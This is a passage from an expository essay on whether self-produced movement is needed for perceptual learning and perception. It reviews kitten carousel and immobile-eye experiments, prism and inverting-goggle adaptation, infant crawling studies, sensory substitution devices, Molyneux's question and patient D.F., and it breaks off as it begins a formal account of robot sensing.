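In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to arrange this with ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. The other two pairs had seen light before the experiment, but only while a holder kept them from walking.

Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness attached to a pivoted bar. The other sat in a small gondola at the far end of the bar, and chains and pulleys made the gondola copy the walking kitten's movements. The kitten in the gondola could move its head and legs, but its leg movements did not move the gondola.

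Held and Hein used three tests. They lowered each kitten towards a table to see whether it stretched out its paws before it touched the surface, and they moved a hand quickly towards its face to see whether it blinked. They also placed it on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a board across it. A patterned surface lay just under the glass on one side of the board and much further down on the other, so a kitten that judged depth by sight should step off on the shallow side.

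In the eight pairs raised in the dark, the walkers began to stretch out their paws after 9 to 63 hours in the drum, about 30 on average. (The review by Bermejo and colleagues mistakenly gives the exposure as eight weeks, which was the age of the youngest kittens when they started.) At that point, the passengers neither stretched out their paws nor blinked. On the cliff, every walker chose the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the passengers chose the two sides about equally often. Yet the passengers' pupils responded to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of running free in a lit room, the passengers also stretched out their paws and avoided the deep side.

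Held and Hein concluded that kittens need visual feedback from their own movements to develop visually guided behaviour. But the kittens that rode in a gondola might have learned to ignore what they saw, or become generally reluctant to respond. In a follow-up, each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. It passed the tests with the eye that had been open during walking and failed with the other. A kitten that was too passive or frightened to respond should have failed with both.

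Froese and Ortiz-Garin report an objection by Prinz that these results don't answer. The passengers may have had the same visual experience as the walkers but not learned which movements to make in response. All three tests measure what a kitten does, and a kitten that steps onto the deep side might not see the depth, or might see it but not yet connect it with where to put its feet.

### Pointing through prisms

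Held had turned to young animals to test what human adults' ability to adapt implied about early development, according to his autobiographical chapter for the Society for Neuroscience. In his experiments with adults, people looked through prisms that shifted everything sideways. Someone whose view shifts 11 degrees to the right at first points too far right. With practice, they correct for the shift, and when they take the prisms off, they point too far left for a while. This aftereffect shows that they haven't just been aiming to one side on purpose.

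In one study, people marked where the corners of a square seemed to be, before and after looking at their hand through a prism. Those who moved the hand themselves adapted, but those who kept it still or had it moved by an experimenter did not. In another study, people wearing prisms either walked around or were pushed in a wheelchair, and again only those who moved themselves adapted.

Held explained this by the correlation between motor commands and reafference. In a stable room, a given movement always has the same sensory result, so a nervous system can learn which sensory change goes with which command. Prisms alter some of these pairings, but the new ones are just as regular, so someone who keeps moving can learn them. A person being pushed in a wheelchair sees the scene shift but has issued no command to walk that could be paired with the shift.

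People still did not adapt when Held and a colleague let them propel the wheelchair with their own hands, even though they controlled where they went and saw the results. Held concluded that the feedback must come from the specific behaviour that has to change, in this case walking. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that people in wheelchairs just need longer because they are learning an unfamiliar activity. On this enactive account, they would adapt eventually, and experienced wheelchair users would adapt sooner. This prediction is clear and would be fairly cheap to test.

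Other researchers had trouble repeating Held's results. Sidney Weinstein and colleagues reported in 1964 that people pushed in a wheelchair adapted as much as people who walked. In 1965, Ian Howard and colleagues had people sit still and watch a rod through prisms. The rod looked as if it would pass to one side of their face, but it touched their lips. Afterwards their pointing had shifted, although they had learned about the prisms entirely from exafference.

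One of Held's experiments seemed especially hard to explain without motor commands. Prisms also make straight lines look curved, and people can adapt to this just by looking at lines for long enough. To rule that out, Held and Jerome Rekosh surrounded people with random spots instead of lines. People who walked around adapted to the curvature much more than those who rode in a cart. But when Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979) partly repeated the experiment in *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, they found no effect with either prism orientation they tried. They suggested it might be necessary "to confront anew the evidence for sensorimotor processes in perception".

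Held's critics had a simpler explanation for adaptation to displacing prisms. A prism makes people see their hand in one place and feel it in another, and they adapt by noticing this mismatch and correcting for it. The mismatch is the same whoever moves the hand, but moving it oneself may help by drawing attention to where it is. Held's procedure made the mismatch easy to miss, since people watched their hand without trying to hit anything. Even the active group corrected for only about a third of the shift, whereas people who aim at a target and see how far they missed adapt more quickly and completely.

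By the 1970s, most researchers in the field thought that self-produced movement helps people adapt but isn't necessary. The psychologist Irvin Rock wrote that it matters "only because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered".

### Toy cars and moving eyes

In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues asked whether the passengers on the carousel had failed because they were bored. None of their own kittens could walk around while in the light. Some sat still and watched toy cars race round a track, while others rode in a go-cart that moved when they closed a switch by lifting their heads. Both groups later avoided the deep side of the visual cliff, but kittens that had spent a similar amount of time in the light with nothing interesting to watch or control did not.

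This refutes the claim that kittens must walk to learn to use visual depth. The toy-car group also had no control over where they went. Walk concluded that movement matters mainly because it directs attention, and that attention to a changing scene can have the same effect.

Enactivists reply that the kittens watching the cars were not passive. They moved their heads and eyes so often that, in Walk's words, they could discover "a world in depth". A kitten that follows a toy car with its head produces the kind of sensorimotor contingency that O'Regan and Noë say perceivers must master to see depth.

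But the kittens riding in the gondola could also move their heads, and they still failed. So head movements aren't sufficient, at least for a kitten that is bored and being carried around by the carousel. Attention and movement are hard to separate here, because a kitten looks around more when something interests it and probably soon loses interest if it can't look around.

In *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments* (1980), Hein describes kittens that could walk freely but could not move the eye they saw with. He took kittens that had grown up in the dark, cut the nerves that move one eye, sewed the other eye shut, and then kept them in a lit laboratory. For 12 weeks, five of them bumped into things and failed to step across gaps accurately. Then the nerves grew back and the eye began to move, and a week later these kittens could run through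 an obstacle course. In another four, Hein cut the nerves where they would not grow back, and these animals still couldn't guide themselves by sight after a year.

The surgery also blurs near objects, but kittens whose sight Hein blurred with eye drops learned normally. Kittens that had grown up in the light and learned to guide themselves before the operation could still do so with the immobile eye. So kittens seem to need eye movements to learn the skill but not to use it.

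This is better evidence for the enactivist reply than anything in Walk's experiment, though it comes from a few animals after drastic surgery. A preliminary study of two kittens also suggests why eye movements matter. Hein left one eye free to move, removed the other, and cut the nerve that carries signals from the eye muscles back to the brain. The remaining eye moved normally, but after two weeks in the light neither kitten could guide itself by sight. Hein inferred that the brain needs information about which way the eye is pointing to work out where things are. An inferential theorist could accept that explanation, because it treats movement as a way to calibrate one source of evidence against another.

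### Running mice

Virtual reality lets researchers control what an animal sees more precisely than Held and Hein could. Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller raised mice in the dark except for sessions in a virtual tunnel (*Visuomotor coupling shapes the functional development of mouse visual cortex*, 2017). Each mouse ran on a ball with its head fixed in front of a screen. For half of the mice, the tunnel moved past as they ran. The others saw a recording of what a mouse in the first group had seen, so their own running had no effect on it.

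The researchers then let all the mice control the tunnel and occasionally froze the picture while a mouse was running. Many cells in the primary visual cortex responded strongly to the freeze in mice that had always controlled the picture, but the response was much weaker in the others. Attinger and colleagues interpret the response as a prediction error, and they think the brain has to learn what to predict from experience of running and seeing together.

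Later work supports the idea that the first experience of moving and seeing has lasting effects. Felix Widmer, Sean O'Toole and Keller (2022) removed from the visual cortex of mice a receptor that brain cells need for learning. When they did this before the mice had ever seen anything, the cells later responded less to unexpected visual changes, and the mice were worse at learning a task that required steering by sight. Removing the receptor after the first visual experience did not have these effects.

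It is less certain whether the cells are comparing a prediction with an input. Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem (2021) found similar responses when a drifting pattern suddenly stopped, even though the pattern had never depended on what the mouse did. They argued that some cells simply respond most strongly to slow or stationary patterns, and that running increases their responses to everything. Anna Vasilevskaya and colleagues (2023) replied that this increase during running could not explain the responses they had measured.

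Even if Attinger and colleagues are right about the cells, their experiment can't show that control is what matters, because, as Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out, the mice without control also lost any consistent relation between moving and seeing. The tunnel could stand still while such a mouse ran and move while it rested. No learner, however active or attentive, could have found a rule connecting the two, because there was none. The carousel experiment has the same flaw, since the passenger's legs moved independently of what it saw.

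Held would hardly have considered this a flaw, since he thought animals learn from this correlation. But it matters if the question is whether an agent must choose its own movements to learn. Testing that requires a learner whose body makes the same movements, with the same sensory results, while someone else chooses the movements.

### The same movements, with one person in charge

Froese and Ortiz-Garin built an apparatus that does this for two people at once. The Enactive Torch is a hand-held device that measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and vibrates with a strength that depends on that distance. They fixed two of these to a sliding bar, and a blindfolded person on each side of a box held one. One person slid the bar past two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, while the other let their hand go along with it. Both hands travelled equally far and felt the same vibrations.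 Each person then said which object was wider. Neither knew that the other was connected to the bar.

Across 60 trials for each of 35 pairs, the people in control were right 70.8% of the time and the people who were moved 72.1%. The difference was well within what chance would produce. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the test statistics runs from an advantage of about 5 percentage points for the people who were moved to about 2 for those in control, so any benefit of control at this task was probably small.

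That is awkward for enactivism, but the task may not have tested perception of width. Those in control had to move at a steady speed, so an object 8 centimetres wide took 1.6 times as long to pass as one of 5 centimetres. Several people said afterwards that they had counted how long each vibration lasted. The task also involved adults who had just two practice trials, so it has little bearing on whether infants or kittens need to move to learn. And O'Regan and Noë require only knowledge of what moving would do, which the passive participants could have gained from a lifetime of moving their own arms.

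Other experiments on mature perception give mixed results. With the silicone spheres, being in control helped only a little once the machine pressed at suitable speeds. Mark Wexler had people watch moving patterns that fit more than one three-dimensional scene. Even when the pattern on the eye was the same, what they saw depended on whether they moved their own head, had somebody else move them, or moved themselves by turning the wheels of a wheelchair. Bermejo and colleagues note that this could support either school. Ecological psychologists can count motor commands among the sources of information that a perceiver picks up, while on the inferential view an efference copy is further evidence about an ambiguous image.

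The results may be mixed partly because people in passive conditions do very different things. In a study by Bermejo and a colleague, blindfolded people learned to reach towards sounds, and an experimenter moved some participants' arms with a sling. One passive participant said she had been practically asleep, while another had followed every movement of his arm closely. Bermejo and colleagues therefore suggest asking separately who starts a movement, who controls it once it is under way, and how closely the learner monitors it. The toy-car kittens, for example, monitored the scene without starting or controlling any travel.

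### Kicking and crawling

Human infants can't take part in experiments like Held and Hein's, but they acquire new ways of moving at known ages, and researchers can sometimes give them a new way of moving earlier than usual. In 1969, Carolyn and David Rovee tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moved when the baby kicked. Within minutes, babies of two or three months were kicking at least twice as often. Babies did not kick more when an experimenter moved the mobile.

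So very young infants can detect and use a sensorimotor contingency. But here they are learning about their own control over the mobile, so it isn't surprising that they have to use that control to discover it. The study doesn't show whether they must also act to learn about things they don't control, such as how far away the floor is.

Mothers report that babies who have just started to crawl would go straight over the edge of a bed, but that they avoid drops within two to four weeks. Babies on the visual cliff change in the same way. In their review, *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) argue that crawling doesn't teach babies to see depth. When an experimenter lowers six-month-olds who can't yet crawl towards the shallow side of a cliff, they stretch out their arms to meet it. They don't do this over the deep side, so they can already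 tell the two apart, but the difference doesn't worry them.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the worry to how babies learn to use vision for balance. As a baby crawls forward, the floor and walls stream past at the edges of its view, and it learns to rely on this flow to stay steady. At the top of a drop, the nearest visible surfaces are suddenly far away and the flow almost disappears. What the baby sees then no longer matches the movement it senses through its inner ear and muscles, so it feels unsteady.

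To test this, researchers randomly assigned some babies who could not yet crawl to drive a small motorised cart by pulling a joystick. The drivers later swayed more than the other babies when the side walls of a room moved past them, and their heart rates rose more over the deep side of a cliff than over the shallow side. The heart-rate effect occurred only to the extent that the swaying effect did, as the theory predicts.

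This is the best experimental evidence that moving oneself affects human development. But the babies without a cart had no comparable movement at all, so the study can't separate the effect of driving from that of being driven. Anderson and colleagues give a reason, unrelated to control, why being carried might be less useful. A baby on an adult's shoulder may face backwards or sideways, so the flow it sees has no regular relation to the direction it is going. Some babies in the comparison group also responded to both the moving walls and the cliff, so there must be other ways to develop this wariness.

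Crawlers are also better at finding hidden things. In one study of babies aged eight and a half months, an experimenter hid a toy repeatedly in one place and then, in full view, in another. After a three-second delay, 76% of babies with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker looked in the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not move around. Babies who dragged themselves on their bellies did no better than those who could not move around, which suggests that moving oneself is not enough. The researchers suspect that belly crawling takes so much effort that babies have little attention left for their surroundings, whereas babies in walkers move easily and can look around.

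What infants learn this way can be quite specific. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that babies who have learned to avoid risky slopes while crawling may go straight down them once they start to walk. Her finding, like Held's wheelchair study, suggests that practice teaches people how a particular way of moving relates to what they see, as well as any general facts about the layout of the world.

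### Sticky mittens

Three-month-olds can rarely pick anything up. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave some of them Velcro-covered mittens that stuck to toys the babies swiped at. After about two weeks of short daily sessions at home, these babies explored objects more than other babies their age. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Needham reported that a few minutes with the mittens changed how babies understood other people. Babies who had already used the mittens looked longer when an adult reached for a new toy than when she reached for the old toy in a new place, as if they had expected her to want the same toy. Babies who had not yet used the mittens showed no such difference.

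Libertus and Needham (2010) added a passive group. Parents moved the toys and touched them to these babies' non-sticky mittens, so the babies saw and felt something similar to what the active group did, without getting hold of anything themselves. Only the active group reached more afterwards.

Other researchers have found less benefit from sticky mittens. Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and Yu Guan (2015) trained some babies with sticky mittens and others with ordinary ones, and the babies with ordinary mittens learned to reach at least as well. Corbetta and colleagues later suggested that parents' encouragement might explain some of the earlier successes. In a critical review, Linda van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck (2021) judged that the published results did not support strong conclusions.

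There is also evidence that babies can learn to make sense of a reach by watching, without the mittens, even if acting sometimes helps. In experiments by Brandon Woo, Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke (2024), three-month-olds with no experience of reaching watched an adult repeatedly reach either for one object, wherever it was, or to one place, whatever was there. The babies learned whether the adult was after the object or the place.

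### How necessary is it?

Self-produced movement often helps adults adapt to prisms or judge widths, probably because it draws attention to the right things and gives the brain a better record of how the body has moved. But adults have managed without it in enough experiments to show that it isn't necessary in general.

Early development is different, because a newborn animal has no earlier practice to draw on. Walking isn't necessary even here, since kittens that watched toy cars learned to avoid a cliff. Some movement may be necessary, and the strongest evidence is Hein's study of immobile eyes, in which a kitten whose only open eye could not move lived in the light for a year without learning to steer by sight. This is evidence that eye movement has an enabling role in guiding movement by vision, not in everything a kitten might see. The eye movements may have contributed information about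 where the eye was pointing. Whether a learner could do as well with the same information about its movements from another source is partly a formal question.

None of these experiments shows that movement is constitutive of perceiving. Bermejo and colleagues use a different kind of argument to defend the claim that activity is part of what perceptual learning is. A person adapting to prisms has to correct errors, and a reach counts as an error only because the person was trying to touch something. Without an activity that has a goal, the learner would have nothing to get right or wrong.

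The activity they have in mind can consist largely of directing attention and need not involve movement. For example, someone who is almost completely paralysed can learn to use a computer that responds to brain signals. On this view, the kittens watching toy cars were active, and so was the man who followed every movement of his arm in the sling. Only the woman who was practically asleep came close to being passive. This makes their claim easy to accept, but an inferential theorist could accept it too, since nobody thinks a learner can do without attention. To make a distinctive claim about the body, defenders of the constitutive view have to identify a kind of bodily activity that a learner could lack while awake and paying attention, and then predict what the learner would fail to perceive.

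## What happens when the link between movement and sensation is altered

Adults have already learned how their view changes as they move, and may no longer need that knowledge to see. To test this, researchers have changed the sensorimotor contingencies of people who already perceive normally. For example, people wearing goggles that turn the view upside down see their hand move down when they raise it.

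Every theory predicts that people wearing inverting goggles will reach the wrong way at first and improve with practice, so the improvement doesn't favor any of them. The theories differ about how things should look afterwards. Sensorimotor enactivists think seeing is the skilled use of sensorimotor contingencies, so someone who has mastered the new ones should again see an overhead lamp as above them. On the inferential view, the brain gets conflicting evidence from the eyes and the body, and it can resolve the conflict by reinterpreting either. Ecological psychologists can point out that many invariants in the optic flow survive the change, so a wearer who moves around should be able to use them again. This predicts what people can perceive, but not whether the scene will look upright.

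### Upside-down goggles

In 1897, the American psychologist George Stratton covered his left eye and, for 81.5 hours over eight days, wore lenses that rotated his right eye's view by 180 degrees. At first he struggled with almost every movement he guided by sight, and the scene seemed to swing whenever he turned his head. Stratton reports in *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* that by the seventh day his hands seldom went in the wrong direction, though they often went too far or not far enough. On a walk that evening, he enjoyed the view for the first time since the experiment began.

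He also wrote that everything was "right side up", but only as long as he felt his body to be where he saw it. When he vividly recalled his body's old position, he seemed to be looking at the scene from an upside-down body. The felt positions of the parts he couldn't see were the slowest to change. Once, as he sat with the fire shining on the top of his head, he closed his eyes and pictured the fire where he had just seen it. As his scalp grew warm, the imagined fire moved to where it would have been before the experiment, because he still felt his scalp in its old place.

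So Stratton used "upright" to mean that sight and touch agreed, which could have happened because his sense of his body changed rather than his vision. His experience after removing the lenses supports this. If his vision had flipped during the week, the normal view should have looked upside down. He found it bewildering and walked into chairs while trying to avoid them, but he recognised the old arrangement at once and wrote that it hardly felt upside down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he had mainly adapted his proprioception.

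Hurley and Noë reject this explanation because they think it implies that people who adapt to goggles that swap left and right would be wrong about their own experience. Things on the right would still look as if they were on the left, but it would seem to the wearer that they looked as if they were on the right. Defenders of the explanation can avoid this implication by saying that the wearer gets used to the reversed look, much as people can learn to read mirror writing fluently although it still looks reversed.

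Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran much longer experiments at the University of Innsbruck, and Kohler once wore goggles for 124 days. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes three typical phases. For about three days, wearers saw everything upside down and might step over a ceiling lamp. By the fifth day, an object could suddenly look upright when they traced its shape with their hands. From the sixth day, they saw everything upright all the time and behaved normally. Unlike Stratton, they saw the world upside down for a few minutes after taking the goggles off, as one would expect if their vision had changed.

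In other accounts of the Innsbruck experiments, adaptation was uneven. Wearers might see one object upright and another upside down, depending on what they knew about each. After adapting to goggles that swapped left and right, some saw most of the scene the right way round while the letters in it still looked reversed. It is hard to imagine a single inner picture in which a signpost is the right way round and the words on it are not. Enactivists take this to show that vision consists of many separate skills. But the same results could occur if the brain uses prior knowledge to interpret an image that stays inverted, because it could succeed with some objects before others.

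David Linden and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1999, using tests that did not rely only on participants' reports. Four men wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they rode bicycles and found their way around a crowded department store. Building shapes from toy bricks still took them twice as long as usual. None of them ever said that the world looked upright.

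One test used discs that were light at one edge and dark at the other. People normally see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump, because the visual system treats light as coming from above. Through the goggles, the same disc looks like a hollow. Three of the men saw it as a hollow throughout, and the fourth gave mixed answers from the fifth day. Brain scans found no change in which parts of the early visual cortex responded to which parts of the image.

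This is good evidence that the brain does not turn the image back over at an early stage. It is weaker evidence about whether a room looks upright, because people interpret shading according to the orientation of the image on the retina, not gravity. A person standing on their head would also see the bumps as hollows, even if they knew which way up the room was.

The philosopher Jan Degenaar, who supports the sensorimotor theory, wore left-right reversing goggles for about 128 hours spread over 31 days. The goggles moved with his head, so turning his head to the right still brought things on the right into view. But to look directly at something on his right while keeping his head still, he had to turn his eyes to the left. After 57 hours, the scene stopped sweeping past when he turned his head. After 123 hours, as he looked slowly around a room, objects began to appear where they really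 were. He could still switch back to seeing them reversed, as one can switch between two ways of seeing a drawing of a cube, but he did not experience the switch as a picture flipping over.

Degenaar's report suggests how both sides could be partly right. With practice, objects can seem to be in different places than they did at first, as the sensorimotor theory predicts, while some other aspect of how they look stays different from normal vision. But the report comes from a single observer who knew what his theory predicted.

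*Monstrous faces and a world transformed* argues that the world doesn't look inverted even when someone first puts on inverting goggles. On this enactive account, the world has lost its practical significance for the wearer, and people call it inverted because they assume that seeing is having an inner picture. This may explain some of wearers' bewilderment. But they also report seeing taps drip upwards and candle flames point down, and a loss of significance doesn't explain these specific reports.

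### Seeing through the skin

Sensory substitution uses one sense to deliver information that people normally gather with another. In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues seated blind volunteers in a converted dental chair with 400 movable Teflon tips in its back. A camera's image controlled the tips, so a shape in front of the camera became a pattern of pressure on the skin.

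Enactivists often cite two basic results of these experiments, which Lenay and Steiner describe in *Beyond the internalism/externalism debate*. When the camera stood still on a table, users could distinguish little and felt the stimulation on their skin. When they moved the camera themselves, they became good at recognising shapes and, after 10 to 15 hours of practice, perceived objects in front of them. Hurley and Noë argue that people have to move the camera to learn that the input now changes with movement the way visual input does, not the way touch does.

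The evidence for this claim is weaker than its fame suggests. According to *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, volunteers in the original chair learned over several days to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones while the camera stood on a tripod and other people moved objects in front of it. Advanced users could even recognise faces. Volunteers performed better when they pointed the camera themselves, but by that account they could already tell the lines apart without doing so. The claim that objects came to seem distant rests largely on reports from a few heavily trained users. In one often-repeated story, a user raised his arms and lurched backwards when someone zoomed the lens without warning, although the tips were pressing on his back.

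Later studies separate what users can do from what they experience. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, note that most people can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two of first using a device that turns images into touch. After two hours with a glove that vibrated to indicate the distance of nearby surfaces, the blind participants in *The Unfolding Space Glove* had not begun to describe objects out in space instead of vibrations on the hand. They had much less practice than Bach-y-Rita's early users, who trained for 20 to 40 hours and in one case 150. But if people can use the new contingencies well enough to get around while still feeling vibrations on the hand, that much skill isn't enough to change what they experience.

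In 2005, Malika Auvray and colleagues gave 60 people a head-mounted camera that turned images into sound, without telling them what it did. In every condition, people could work out that the sounds were linked to their movements. They were less likely to conclude that they were in a space containing objects. So noticing a sensorimotor contingency isn't enough to make something seem to exist in the outside world.

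Lenay and Steiner reduced the device to a single light sensor on the hand and a single vibrator, which was either on or off. After a few minutes of moving the arm and wrist, blind and blindfolded people could point to a lamp and say roughly how far away it was. At any one moment the vibrator conveyed no information about distance, but the movements did. Suppose someone points a straight arm at the lamp, swings it sideways by an angle *a*, and then has to bend the wrist back by an angle *c* to find the light again. If *b* is the distance from shoulder to wrist, the lamp's distance from the shoulder is:

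L = b × sin c / sin (c − a)

If *b* is 60 centimetres and the swing is 10 degrees, a wrist angle of 20 degrees means the lamp is about 1.2 metres away, and an angle of 14 degrees means it is about 2.1 metres away. At 13 degrees it would be 2.6 metres away, so a small error in sensing the wrist angle changes the distance estimate more when the lamp is far away.

Lenay and Steiner think the user's activity constitutes the space in which the lamp appears, without any representation of that space in the brain. The formula fits at least as well with the inferential view that the brain triangulates from proprioception. In 2010, Joshua Siegle and William Warren tried to distinguish between these accounts using a similar device. They told some people to attend to the light and others to attend to the vibrations and the position of their arm. Only the first group became better at judging distance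 with practice. This counts against the idea that users deliberately work out the distance from what they feel, but not against unconscious inference.

In *Perceiving at a distance*, Lenay (2021) concluded that one person's sensorimotor regularities can't fully explain why an object seems to be at a distance. A perceiver has to grasp the space in between as a set of places where they or the object could be, and a single path through those regularities doesn't provide that. Lenay now looks for the explanation in interactions between perceivers.

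On Block's simpler interpretation, users feel touch and get spatial information from it, just as people can feel the shape of a key in their pocket. They can still attend to the tickling on their skin whenever they like. Deroy and Auvray compare the skill to reading. A fluent reader hardly notices the letters and thinks about what the words mean, but still reads by sight rather than with a new sense. Similarly, someone trained with a device might stop noticing the vibrations without starting to see.

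This comparison explains why training takes so long and why the original sensation remains available. It explains less well why the user lurched backwards, since a printed word doesn't usually make a reader duck. But he may have reacted to a rapidly spreading pattern of touch that he had learned in training to treat as a sign of something approaching.

Another, simpler explanation for why controlling the camera helps is that people who don't know how it is moving can't tell whether a change in what they feel on their skin comes from the camera moving or the object moving. To settle this, an experiment would need to give passive users full information about the camera's movements. Froese and Ortiz-Garin's paired study came close, and the people whose hands were moved did just as well, but it tested judgements of width, not whether objects seemed distant.

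### A sense of north

Devices can also provide information that no human sense normally gathers. In 2005, Saskia Nagel and colleagues gave four people a belt of vibrators connected to a compass, so that the vibrator facing north always buzzed. When the wearer turned right, the buzzing moved left around the waist. The researchers wanted to know whether mastering this new sensorimotor contingency would create a new kind of experience.

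After six weeks, the belt helped its wearers in navigation tests and affected the reflex eye movements that occur when the body rotates. Only two of the four wearers said the quality of their experience had changed. In a seven-week study in 2016, Sabine König and colleagues found changes in sleep and brain activity, and wearers reported that they perceived space differently and trusted their sense of direction more. These reports are hard to interpret because people who volunteer to wear a buzzing belt for weeks may well expect to feel something new.

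A controlled study by Vincent Schmidt and colleagues in 2023 compared 27 people who had trained with the belt for six weeks to 26 who had neither the belt nor the training. Everyone explored a virtual village for two and a half hours. Afterwards the belt group pointed more accurately towards north and towards buildings they couldn't see, and knew the routes slightly better. This shows that people can use the new information to learn the layout of a place, but not that they perceive north, because someone who had spent six weeks looking at an ordinary compass might also have learned more.

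Frank Schumann and O'Regan found better evidence of a perceptual change in 2017. Their headphones played a sound that seemed to come from the north, but the sound moved too much or too little as people turned. After brief training, people misjudged how far they had turned even with the sound off. They could not have been consulting the device then, so it had altered how they sensed their own rotation. However, the device changed an existing sense of turning, and an inferential theorist would expect the brain to recalibrate one source of evidence against another that seems reliable.

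### Seeing after years of blindness

In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight as soon as they could see. George Berkeley argued in 1709 that people can judge distance and solid shape by sight only because they learn which sights go with which movements and touches. If he was right, the newly sighted person should not recognise the shapes.

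In 2011, decades after his work with kittens, Held and colleagues in India tested whether people who had just gained sight could recognize by sight a shape they had only felt. Their five patients, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth, mostly because of cataracts, and took the test within two days of surgery. Each patient examined a toy shape and then chose the same shape from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three of them took the test again later and did much better, one after only five days.

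So people don't automatically know what a felt shape will look like, but they can learn it quickly and without special training. The 92% result also shows that the patients could distinguish the shapes by sight before they could connect them with touch. This is a problem for Berkeley if he means that sight conveys nothing about shape until we have learned to interpret it through touch.

The philosopher John Schwenkler objects that the patients may have matched flat patterns of light and dark without seeing solid shapes. They would then have had no solid shape in view to compare with the one they had felt, even if the two senses were connected from birth. He suggests repeating the test but making the shapes easier to see, for example by letting patients walk around them. This would also test embodied theories better, because Held's patients had moved their hands over objects all their lives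 but had hardly ever seen how a solid object's appearance changed as they moved. Their failure could come from a lack of that practice, poor eyesight, or a missing link between the senses.

### Two visual pathways

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as D.F., and she could no longer recognise objects by their shape. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale showed her a slot that they could set at different angles. She couldn't turn a card to match the slot's angle when they asked her to, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand approached. She also opened her fingers to the right width to pick up blocks that she couldn't tell apart by sight.

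Milner and Goodale concluded that a ventral pathway along the lower part of the brain produces conscious vision, and that a dorsal pathway along the upper part guides movement. In their view, people can never be conscious of the visual information that the dorsal pathway uses. Critics of enactivism argue that if seeing and acting are this separate, seeing cannot be a bodily skill.

Noë replies that his theory concerns knowledge of how movement changes sensation, not the ability to use vision to guide a hand. This is a fair answer to the claim that D.F. refutes him, but her case still needs an explanation. She could see normally until she was 34, and she can still move her eyes and walk around things. If seeing shapes consists in practical knowledge of how their appearance changes as one moves, the injury must have destroyed that knowledge while leaving her skill at grasping intact. That may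 be true, but showing it would require a test other than her failure to see shapes.

Researchers have also questioned how separate D.F.'s abilities are. In 2012, Thomas Schenk used a mirror to show her a block where there was sometimes nothing to grasp. When her hand closed on nothing, her grip no longer matched the block's width. Robert Whitwell and colleagues then found that her grip did match if she touched an object at the end of each reach, even if that object was always the same width. Touching it couldn't have taught her the different widths she saw, so vision must have been guiding her hand, but apparently only when the reach ended in a real grasp.

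Freud, Behrmann and Snow (2020), in *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, criticise the division between perception and action pathways, arguing that the dorsal pathway contributes to both. Monkeys became worse at perceiving three-dimensional structure when experimenters temporarily inactivated part of this pathway. In people, it responds to shapes even when they have no action to perform, and sometimes earlier than the ventral pathway, so it isn't just receiving the ventral pathway's results. Freud and colleagues suggest that it detects properties that matter for possible actions, which is close to Gibson's idea that people see affordances.

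If they are right, the two pathways are a weaker objection to embodied theories than they seemed in the 1990s. But the brain could use the same measurements of shape for perceiving and acting even if perception is not a kind of action. It could also represent possible actions, as an inferential theorist would expect.

### Seeing without moving

People's eyes jump to a new point about three times a second. In 1997, Iain Gilchrist, Valerie Brown and John Findlay described a young woman, known as A.I., whose eyes had never been able to move. She could read and search for objects almost normally, and her head made quick jumps from point to point, with pauses in between, much as other people's eyes do.

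Enactivists can say that she has the same sensorimotor contingencies at a coarser level, since she also moves to bring things into the centre of her view. This is plausible, although head movements can't always replace eye movements adequately. Hein's kittens with permanently immobile eyes could also move their heads, but they never learned to guide themselves by sight.

Some change in the input seems necessary for seeing. Even when people stare at a point, their eyes make tiny movements. In the 1950s, researchers used a device attached to a contact lens to keep an image on the same receptors despite these movements, and the image faded within seconds. But it comes back if it flickers or if the experimenter shifts it, so the viewer doesn't have to cause the change.

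Paralysis separates the intention to move from the movement. When people whose eye muscles are partly paralysed try to look to the right, the scene appears to jump to the right. According to the efference-copy account, this happens because the image on the retina hasn't shifted to cancel the copy of the command. The command affects where things appear to be even though the eye stays still, which supports the view that motor signals contribute to perception but doesn't show that people need them to see at all.

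In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues inject him with curare until he was completely paralysed and needed a machine to breathe. Afterwards he accurately described what they had said and done, and reported that his mind and senses had stayed clear. This rules out the idea that perceiving requires moving one's body at the time. But O'Regan and Noë claim only that perceiving requires practical knowledge gained from earlier movement. Testing their view would require someone who had been unable to move even their eyes or head since birth, and that person would have great difficulty telling anyone what they could see.

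## What an agent can find out with given sensors and movements

Every person and animal in these experiments had an evolved brain and some history of moving, so it is hard to tell what the movement itself contributed. Mathematicians and roboticists can avoid this difficulty by fully specifying an imaginary agent and working out what it could learn. They can then prove that the agent could never discover certain facts, no matter how long it explored or how well it reasoned.

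### Rings and corridors

Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, describe everything outside a robot's control program by a set of states, a set of actions and two rules:

next state = f(x, u)

sensor reading = h(x)

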